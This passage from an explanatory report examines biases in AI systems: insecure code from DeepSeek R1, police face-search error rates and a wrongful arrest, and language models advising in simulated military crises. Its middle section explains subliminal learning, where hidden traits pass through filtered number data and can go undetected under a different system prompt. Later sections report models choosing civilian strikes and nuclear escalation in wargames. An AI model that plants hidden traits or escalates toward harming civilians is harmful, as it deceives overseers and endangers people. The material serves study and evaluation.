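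The replication also produced a very different baseline, with its judge rating 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even with neutral wording. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) reports a third test, which found a much lower rate for the same model.

| Test | Tasks | Who or what graded the code | Vulnerable code from R1 without political wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 50 | Language model | 19% |
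| gersonkroiz | 20 | Language model | 85% |
| SecDrift | 9 | Fixed rules | 1.8% |

The figure from *SecDrift* covers only the 43% of requests for which R1 wrote any code. Fixed rules also miss real flaws. Two reviewers checked 90 programs from categories in which the software had flagged nothing and found vulnerabilities in 24. A single published vulnerability rate therefore means little unless the buyer knows which tasks were tested and how the code was graded.

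*SecDrift* tested whether ordinary context affects the code by requesting programs for settings such as hospitals, banks and nuclear plants, without political wording. The software flagged 14.0% of the programs requested with neutral wording and 11.4% of those requested with industry wording, a difference that could be due to chance. If R1 does write worse code for clients in Tibet, the cause is probably something specific to the sensitive words rather than the extra detail.

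### Passing a leaning to another model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller version of R1 made this way, by further training a Llama model from the US company Meta on R1's answers. It showed the same pattern of insecure code, often more strongly, so choosing a model with an American base would not have avoided the problem.

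Distillation can pass on a teacher's flaw even while it improves the student's average performance. In an experiment on face images, *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) used a teacher that was more accurate than the student overall but relatively poor on one racial group. After distillation, the student was more accurate overall but had improved less on that group.

In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) allege that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used outputs from American models to train R1 and V3. If so, a company that adapts a distilled version of R1 may inherit the combined choices of several developers.

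Removing every biased statement from a teacher model's outputs may not stop a student model from picking up the bias. In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that shows this, called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a version of Qwen.

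A toy model shows how numbers could carry a liking for owls from teacher to student if both share a base model. Suppose the base model has two parameters, *p* and *q*, both 0. Its answer to a number question is *p* + *q*, and its liking for owls is *p*. Setting *p* to 1 creates an owl-loving teacher and also changes the answer from 0 to 1. A student that starts from the base model then learns to answer 1. Both parameters affect the answer equally, so training raises each to 0.5, which gives the student half the teacher's liking for owls. The same training would not change the liking for owls in a student with a different design, where that liking depended on a third parameter.

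The reasoning extends to larger models. Let Δ be a small difference between the teacher's parameters and the base model's, and let the matrix *J* record how much each output changes with each parameter. If the loss is the squared error, one small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student by *η*JᵀJΔ, where *η* is the step size. To see how far this goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

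Δ · (*η*JᵀJΔ) = *η*|JΔ|²

A square is never negative, so the step cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the training questions are about. The argument holds only if both models start from the same parameters, and it does not guarantee that the student will move far enough for the trait to be noticeable.

In practice the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, a common method that needs little compute because it leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small add-on. The effect depended heavily on the add-on's size, called its rank. A preference for owls passed on most strongly at rank 64 and one for cats at rank 8, while a preference for dolphins did not pass on. The effect disappeared when the team trained all of a model's parameters.

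It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's question. The table shows how often, at rank 32, students of a teacher model with a preference for wolves named wolves. Before this training, the rate was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
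| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

A student trained with the ChatGPT prompt named wolves 95.7% of the time when tested with that prompt but only 0.7% of the time with Qwen's, so a tester who used Qwen's would have missed the preference. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, but that would still leave many adopters exposed, because they use LoRA to save computing power. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same explanation applies to the GPT results.

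*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) looked for the hidden signal in 7,288 sequences from a model with a preference for owls. In an average sequence, five tokens accounted for about 67% of the measurable difference between that model and a neutral one. Deleting such tokens could weaken the transfer, but a developer would first have to know which preference to look for.

*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) tests a method for identifying the topic of a hidden bias by comparing a suspect dataset with clean answers. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.83 when the researchers knew which model had produced the data and 0.46 when they did not. A buyer of an undocumented model would usually have neither the dataset nor a reliable account of where it came from.

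### Leanings in Western models

US models have leanings too. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, discusses DeepSeek alongside Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Skewed data can produce a national leaning without any political instruction, as happened with image classifiers trained on ImageNet, which contains many American photographs.

CAISI's narrative tests measure agreement only with the Chinese government's positions, so they cannot reveal a leaning towards another government's. A US or European model could score close to zero and still repeat its own government's misleading claims. A defence ministry outside the United States would need questions about American and European positions as well as Chinese ones.

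### What a buyer can inspect

An organisation can train its own model, adapt an open-weight one or pay for access to a model on another company's servers.

| Option | Training data | Parameters | Control over updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model | Open to the buyer | Open to the buyer | Buyer |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Usually only the buyer's own additions | Open to the buyer | Buyer |
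| Buy access | Usually closed | Closed | Provider |

Training its own model gives the buyer the most information, but it costs much more and does not guarantee clean data. Even a fairly small language model needs far more training text than any staff could read. An organisation that saves money by training on another model's outputs may inherit that model's biases.

The buyer of an open-weight model can scan its parameters for simple backdoors, study its internal signals and keep using the exact version that passed its tests. The buyer can also weaken a known unwanted behaviour through further training, but has to supply its own protection against hijacking. Future versions may be harder to get. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reported in 2026 that Washington was preparing action against Chinese AI companies while Beijing considered export restrictions on their models.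 The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees add that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

An organisation that buys access to a model can examine only the model's answers. It benefits from the provider's safeguards, but the provider may replace the model after the organisation has tested it.

Whichever option the buyer chooses, CrowdStrike advises testing the model in the setting where it will be used, because generic benchmarks are not enough. For example, a ministry that wants summaries of reports about Taiwan should test the model on such reports, in both Chinese and English, with the system prompt it will use in service.

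## Police face search and its unequal error rates

UK police search for faces in the Police National Database using software that the Home Office, the interior ministry, bought from the German company Cognitec. In December 2025 the Home Office published an independent test of the software. At one setting, searches for women who were not in the database returned a false match about 10% of the time for Black women and 0.1% of the time for white women. Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year. They had changed the setting to reduce the bias, then reversed the change.

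Police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 of these searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

### How a face search works

A search starts with a probe image, such as a still from a security camera. The software finds the face, lines it up by the eyes and passes it through a neural network, which turns it into a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on photographs of many people so that two pictures of one person give similar vectors and pictures of different people do not. The software converts every photograph in the database the same way.

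One common measure of similarity multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the products. With vectors of only three numbers, a probe of (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores 0.96 against (0.8, 0.6, 0) and 0.48 against (0, 0.6, 0.8). The software ranks the photographs by score and returns the highest-scoring ones as candidates. Police can set a threshold so that only candidates who score above it count as possible matches. A threshold of 0.9 would keep the first photograph and drop the second.

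Without a threshold, a search almost always returns somebody, even if the person in the probe image is not in the database. A high score means that two faces look alike, but they may still belong to different people. The volunteers in the UK test included a pair of identical twins, whose photographs scored as high against each other as two pictures of one person usually do.

### The National Physical Laboratory's test

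*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, most of them actors and extras. The volunteers posed in 2022 for custody-style portraits, phone and camera pictures, and selfies. The laboratory added the custody-style portraits to about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally between Asian, Black and white people of each sex. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portraits were in this database, and 3,914 after removing the portrait of the person it was searching for.

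When the person was in the database and no threshold was applied, the correct photograph ranked first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Large differences between groups appeared in searches for people who were not in the database. The table converts the laboratory's false positive rates for these searches into false matches per 1,000 searches, counting each search that returned at least one wrong person. The last row covers people who were in the database.

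| Per 1,000 searches | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, false matches | 0 | 12 | 99 | 385 | 716 |
| Asian women, false matches | 0 | 0 | 30 | 209 | 480 |
| Asian men, false matches | 0 | 4 | 53 | 158 | 386 |
| Black men, false matches | 0 | 0 | 4 | 62 | 268 |
| White women, false matches | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 149 |
| White men, false matches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 84 |
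| All groups, correct matches | 919 | 974 | 990 | 995 | 998 |

At a match threshold of 0.80, Black women had 99 times as many false matches as white women. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 cut the ratio to less than five but widened the gap from 98 extra false matches per 1,000 searches to 567. The false positive rate also differed by age. At 0.80, it was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

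At the highest threshold, 0.90, the software returned no false matches but missed more people who were in the database. It failed to return the right photograph in 170 of every 1,000 searches for Black men, compared with 10 of every 1,000 for Asian men.

The ratio of 99 is imprecise. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and the margin of error on their 9.9% error rate runs from about 5% to 15%. The standard error of the 0.04% rate for all white volunteers is as large as the rate, so that rate probably comes from one person's photographs. The direction of the difference is clear, since chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand tests.

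The real database is also more than 100 times larger than the one in the test, which gives each search more chances to find a lookalike. If every comparison carried the same independent chance of a false match, an overall rate of 2.7% at 0.80 would grow to about 94%. Some faces resemble many others, so comparisons are not independent and the true figure is probably lower. The table may still understate the number of false matches in real searches. The gap between groups could be narrower than in the test, because the real database probably contains far more white men for other white men to be confused with.

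### How police chose the threshold

According to a minister's account reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), the laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, and the final report arrived in April 2025.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold for matches. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

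The forces' complaint depends on the lost leads having been useful. In the laboratory's test, even raising the setting from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of the correct matches. If police photographs behaved like the test photographs, a fall to 14% would mean that at most about 15% of searches had returned the right person before the change, and that most of the lost leads were false. If police photographs are much worse, correct matches would also score lower, and the stricter setting would have discarded many of them. The change probably removed both false leads and many correct matches.

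The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office does say that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rates are clearly unequal.

By the time the Home Office published the test, it had bought a replacement algorithm from the French company Idemia and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The police had reissued their guidance on checking matches by eye. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard of the bias only the week before, which its deputy commissioner called "disappointing" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

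The government went further in November 2026, when the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promised a law setting out when police may use the technology, and a new independent body with powers to enforce standards.

### Where the differences come from

The largest study of the problem is NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs from US government files. When comparing two photographs, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Women had more false matches than men. Black women had the highest false-match rates in database searches, as they did in the UK test six years later.

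The usual explanation is the training images. A network trained on few images of Black women learns little about what distinguishes them, so it may give different Black women similar vectors. The 2019 study offers a natural test of this, because developers in different countries probably train on different faces. Many algorithms from US developers had high false positive rates for East Asian faces, while several developed in China had low ones.

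That result is strong evidence that the differences are not inherent to faces, and training data is the most likely cause. It doesn't prove that training data is the cause, because developers rarely disclose their training images and may differ in other ways. The number of training images may not explain every difference, since women had more false matches than men across most of the algorithms and countries in the study.

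Camera exposure is another possible cause. A camera set for light skin can underexpose dark skin, and the lost detail makes two pictures of the same person look less alike. This should mainly cause missed matches. The 2019 study found large differences in false matches even on good-quality application photographs, so poor exposure cannot be the whole explanation. It also cannot fully explain why, in the UK results, Black women had about 25 times as many false matches as Black men at 0.80, since underexposure would affect both.

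The network makes one group's faces score higher than another's, but the threshold determines how many errors result. Police can change the threshold in a day, whereas only the developer can retrain the network.

### Whether better algorithms solve the problem

Defenders of the technology reply that the best current algorithms show only small differences in error rates between groups, and some good evidence supports them. In the 2019 study, some of the most accurate search algorithms were also among those with the smallest differences. Police were also using old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated it several times since.

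The National Physical Laboratory also tested NeoFace, from the Japanese company NEC, in work published in 2023. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that NeoFace produced no false matches at thresholds of 0.64 or higher against about 178,000 photographs. Between 0.60 and 0.62 it produced eight false matches, with no statistically significant difference between groups, but eight is too few to reveal any difference that isn't extreme. At 0.58 and below, according to Computer Weekly, significantly more Black people had false matches than Asian or white people.

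A better algorithm can therefore still have unequal error rates at a low threshold. The Home Office says police can use the Idemia algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation". But the old Cognitec software also met that description at a threshold of 0.85, where it still found 97.4% of the people who were in the test database. Equal error rates depend largely on whether police will accept a stricter setting that gives them fewer leads.

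NIST has continued its tests since 2019, and very large ratios remain. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face-comparison software, cites the Federation of American Scientists on the top-performing system as of March 2025. That system's false matches were 358 times as common among women from West Africa over 65 as among men from Eastern Europe aged 35 to 50. These are two extreme groups, and both rates may be tiny. If the lower rate were one in a million comparisons, the higher would be about one in 2,800. That might be tolerable for unlocking a phone, but a police search involves millions of comparisons.

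Image quality is the larger weakness in the reply. The UK test photographs were in focus, with the whole face visible and about 200 pixels between the eyes, while police often have a distant figure on a security camera. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that inspectors found users uploading blurred images and images with several faces in them. Poor images lower the scores of correct matches, which gives police a reason to lower the threshold, and doing so brings back the false matches.

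### An arrest in Detroit

In October 2018 somebody stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. According to Kashmir Hill's New York Times article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), a state police examiner ran a still from the shop's security video through a face search. The search returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived nearby. The examiner's report stated in capital letters that the result was only an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest.

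Detectives needed other evidence, so they put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six. They showed it to a security contractor who had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the video. The contractor picked Williams. This identification added almost no evidence, because the search had already returned Williams as someone who resembled the man in that video. The detectives did not ask Williams where he had been at the time.

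Police arrested Williams in January 2020 on his driveway, in front of his wife and daughters. When detectives showed him the still the next day, he held it beside his face to show that it was somebody else. One detective said the computer must have got it wrong, but Williams stayed in custody until that evening, about 30 hours after his arrest. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest people based solely on a face search or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

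### Human checks in Britain and on American streets

The UK's main safeguard also relies on people. A trained operator reviews the candidate matches, and an investigating officer then looks for other evidence. The November 2026 inspection, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, found that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and that some acted without making enough further enquiries, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. The inspectors also reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

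Police documents seen by Wilding and Boffey recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches up to November 2025. Russell Webster, a website on crime and drugs policy, links the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. The lack of earlier reports is weak evidence that there were no earlier wrongful arrests, because inspectors found that police do not always log their searches. CaraComp gives the inspectors' total as 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. These figures do not include the number of correct matches, which would matter most.

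In the United States, immigration officers use face search on people they encounter. The news site 404 Media revealed in 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that compares a person's face with government photographs. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of someone's status, which an officer could give more weight than a birth certificate.

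In *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* (2026), 404 Media reported an official's testimony about a woman detained in Oregon. Officers photographed her twice, and the app returned two different names, both wrong. One case cannot give an error rate, but these contradictory results show why it is unsafe to treat a match as definitive.

### Equal error rates or equal precision

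Suppose a police force found an algorithm with the same false positive rate for every group. Its matches could still be less trustworthy for one group than for another. Let *p* be the share of searches in which the person is in the database, *t* the share of those people whom the software finds, and *f* the false positive rate. Then

precision = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

In the example below, *t* is 90% and *f* is 5% for both groups. Only the base rate *p* differs.

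| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Person is in the database | 500 | 100 |
| Correct matches | 450 | 90 |
| False matches | 25 | 45 |
| Precision | 95% | 67% |

An officer who has learned from group A that matches are nearly always right will be wrong about one in three matches for group B. To give both groups a precision of 95%, the force would have to cut group B's false matches from 45 to 5, which would lower that group's false positive rate to 0.56%, a ninth of group A's. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect system cannot have equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Here, a force could equalise both precision and false positive rates only by finding a much smaller share of the people in group A.

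The base rate partly reflects earlier policing. If police arrest one group more readily, more of its members are in the database, so more searches for that group find the right person and precision rises. Precision could therefore be equal across groups even when police treat them unequally.

Neither measure shows how likely a search is to return the photograph of an innocent person in the database. That also depends on whom police search for, which can matter more than the algorithm's own bias. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the effect for searches that followed the pattern of recent arrests, at a threshold of 0.70. White men made up 69% of those arrests but would be 29% of the people wrongly returned as the top match. Asian men made up 7% of arrests but would be 27% of the people wrongly returned, and Black women made up 1% but would be 9%. If police instead searched equally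 often for all six groups, Black women's share would be 37%.

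## Language models as advisers in simulated international crises

Language models can also give biased military and diplomatic advice. Such biases are harder to detect than a misidentified tank, because a question such as how to respond to a blockade usually has no agreed right answer. The US military's Thunderforge project, which began in 2025, aims to use language models to draft operations plans and test courses of action in automated wargames.

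Researchers have tested commercial models in many simulated crises. The advice varied widely between models and, in several tests, with the countries named in the prompt, but the results conflict on which countries get more forceful advice.

### Civilian targets in a simulated air war

Much of this research builds on an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight fictional countries, which responded to one another over 14 simulated days by choosing from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested, which are now several generations old, tended to escalate, even from a neutral start, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

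*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the software to study which targets models choose. Six unnamed countries fight an air war for 14 turns, and each picks three of 30 actions per turn. Fifteen of the actions are strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran the war 30 times with each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, setting ten runs in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

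Drinkall measured legal risk by counting strikes on civilian targets and strikes on dual-use targets. Striking civilian targets appears to break the legal rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from military objectives, while striking dual-use targets may be lawful but needs careful weighing.

| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
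| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The gap between Llama and Gemini in civilian strikes is too large to be explained by chance, but the differences in dual-use strikes could be due to chance.

In each run, six countries take three actions in each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 choices. A program choosing at random would hit civilian targets 42 times per run on average, and even Llama did so only about a twelfth as often. The models mostly avoided such targets, but with so many choices per run, many runs still included an apparently unlawful strike. Drinkall also acknowledges that the menu of actions, half of which are strikes, may have encouraged aggression.

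To measure moral harm, Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. Each number is the average of only three real incidents, so it is useful for comparing models but not for predicting deaths. Expected casualties per strike averaged 28.4 for Llama and 17.6 for Gemini. Across all models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a shorter test would have understated the harm.

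The region made little difference to civilian strikes but had some effect on dual-use strikes. Gemini chose 1.82 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and Llama chose 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. With only ten runs for each model in each region, the study could easily have missed smaller effects. Its evidence that the choice of model matters is stronger than its evidence that regional bias is absent. Because the countries had no names, the study could not show whether a model treats real countries differently.

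### How a country-swap test works

Testers check whether a model's advice depends on which countries are involved by writing a crisis scenario with blanks for the country names. They fill in the blanks, ask the model for a recommendation, then swap the names and ask again. Nothing else changes, so a consistent difference in how often the model recommends force must come from the names.

Suppose testers write 200 crises between countries A and B. For each crisis, they ask the model to advise A, then swap the names and ask it to advise B in the same position. The model recommends force in 60 crises when advising A (30%) and in 44 when advising B (22%). The table groups the crises by the model's two answers.

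| | Force for B | No force for B |
|---|---|---|
| Force for A | 40 | 20 |
| No force for A | 4 | 136 |

Only the 24 crises in which the advice changed help show whether the names affected it. A model's answers vary from run to run, but random variation alone would change the advice about equally often in each direction, for a split of about 12 to 12. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would happen by chance about once in 650 tests.

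The size of the difference is 8 percentage points. If *b* and *c* are the two kinds of changed answer and *n* is the number of crises, its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(24 − 16²/200) / 200 = 0.024

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 4.7 points, so the true difference probably lies between 3 and 13 points. A tester who ignored the pairing and treated the 30% and 22% as results from unrelated sets of crises would get a margin of 8.6 points and might conclude that the names made no difference.

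Swapping the two countries' names changes both the country receiving the advice and the country on the other side. *PowerBench* (2026) separated the two effects by varying the user's country and the target's country in requests to 24 models and counting refusals. In some types of request the target's country mattered more, which produced a net bias against the United States. In another type the user's country mattered more, and the net bias favoured the United States. In a set of control requests the two effects were about equal and cancelled out, so swapping the names would have revealed neither.

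Written advice is harder to count than choices from a fixed list. *Poli-Bias* (2026) therefore uses a judge model to assess whether the answers to two legally identical conflicts differ and which country they favour.

### Differences between models and countries

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI have run the largest of these tests. The first, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), used 400 expert-written scenarios in which the countries could be swapped, producing 66,473 questions. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

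The same group later tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 151 nuclear policy scenarios (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*). By varying the countries and wording, they collected about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so the developer's nationality does not explain the gap. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

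The country being advised mattered about as much as the model giving the advice. The models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. France ranked with Russia, and China came just below Britain, so the results did not split simply between the West and its rivals.

In the 2025 test, the United States received some of the most forceful advice, but in the 2026 test it received the fewest nuclear recommendations. The two tests used different models, and threatening nuclear war differs from sending a warship, so the results need not conflict. But a buyer can't assume that a tendency found with one set of questions will hold for another. In the 2026 test, for example, Claude never recommended nuclear use but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

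Differences in the advice given to different countries may reflect their real strategies rather than a bias. Nobody knows how often a model should recommend nuclear threats to Pakistan, whose real strategy includes threatening early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues read a sample of the 2026 answers and found that a quarter of those advising China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and ignoring that promise would make the advice worse.

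The results of an informal test on a newer model are harder to explain that way. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, told models that an enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 of their civilians and that destroying it would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 led a fictional country, it ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs if the enemy civilians were Chinese, 13 if they were French and none if they were American. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when it led the United States against China, and in none of 12 when the roles were reversed.

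A result that lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. But every run used the same scenario, so the test shows a strong leaning only in that scenario. Fitoussi found a weaker version of the pattern in Haiku 5.5 and did not find it in Opus 5.5, although both models come from the same company as Sonnet.

### Nuclear crises played to the end

A game played over several turns can show how a model behaves as a crisis develops, which a single question cannot. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, against each other or against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

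At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The bottom row represents only three events. In one, Gemini chose all-out war. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action and the game raised it to the maximum, under a rule that sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident. A forum post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that Payne still describes GPT as "willing" to go that far.

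GPT-5.2 played much more aggressively in games with a deadline. It crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. A tester who used only open-ended games would have judged it the most restrained of the three models. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the difference.

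No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. At most, the models reduced the violence. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time.

Nuclear use occurred in 95% of Payne's games, but nuclear recommendations in the 2026 benchmark almost never went beyond threats. Part of the difference arises because the 95% figure counts whole games rather than individual choices. A game lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about half the games would include it. The rest of the difference is probably due to the setting, since Payne's models faced an opponent and could win or lose, while the benchmark's models only answered a single question.

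### Where the leanings come from

Rivera and colleagues suggested that the models may have escalated because of their training data, since scholars of international relations write far more about how countries escalate than about how they de-escalate. Testing this directly would require training one model with that literature and another without it, which none of these researchers did.

Researchers have compared models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers tune a pretrained model with example answers and human ratings. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked both versions of seven small open-weight models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. They swapped the countries' roles and order, and also asked which had acted *less* justifiably, to exclude models that preferred one position on the list.

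Each preference is expressed in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 is neutral. Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored a near-neutral −0.15 for China. Afterwards it scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. All three Western developers' models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese developers' models moved towards it, though only Qwen ended up clearly favouring it. A match with the developer's side in six of seven cases would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the general pattern is weaker evidence than the Qwen result.

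The preference did not depend on facts about real countries. Among invented country names, Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least. Telling Qwen to be neutral reduced its preference for China by 36 to 56%, depending on the question.

This is the best available evidence that tuning, and not only the training text, can create a national leaning. It does not show which part of the tuning was responsible, or whether the developers intended the result, as they may have with the state narratives in some Chinese models. The untuned models may also have had preferences that multiple-choice questions did not reveal. The models were asked to judge who was right, which is a different task from recommending what to do next.

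Tuning on human ratings may make models less warlike overall, even where it also makes them favour a particular country. In Rivera and colleagues' games, GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only model without such tuning. Payne suggests such tuning also explains GPT-5.2's restraint when there was no deadline, but had no untuned version for comparison.

The wording of the prompt is easier to test because anyone can change it. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model from the French company Mistral. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

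The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that users can steer a model. Countries in the game still escalated, though less, and a user can also steer a model towards escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated crisis over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, while emphasising legal norms strongly reduced escalation. In the 2026 nuclear benchmark, adding that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 points and GPT's and GLM's by 4. The other models' rates did not rise significantly.

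Role-play is the hardest cause to isolate. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when it was posed as a move in an academic game. The researchers scripted nine rounds of rising tension between two fictional countries, had the model choose the tenth move, and varied only the language. Some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Because every version was a game, this shows an effect of language but not how much the role-play contributed. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two wargamers who ran their own simulated crisis with AI players, write that they don't know the answer.

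### Comparisons with people

A model that escalates in half its games might still escalate less often than the officers it advises. Neither Drinkall nor the two CSIS benchmarks included human players, so their results cannot show how models compare with people.

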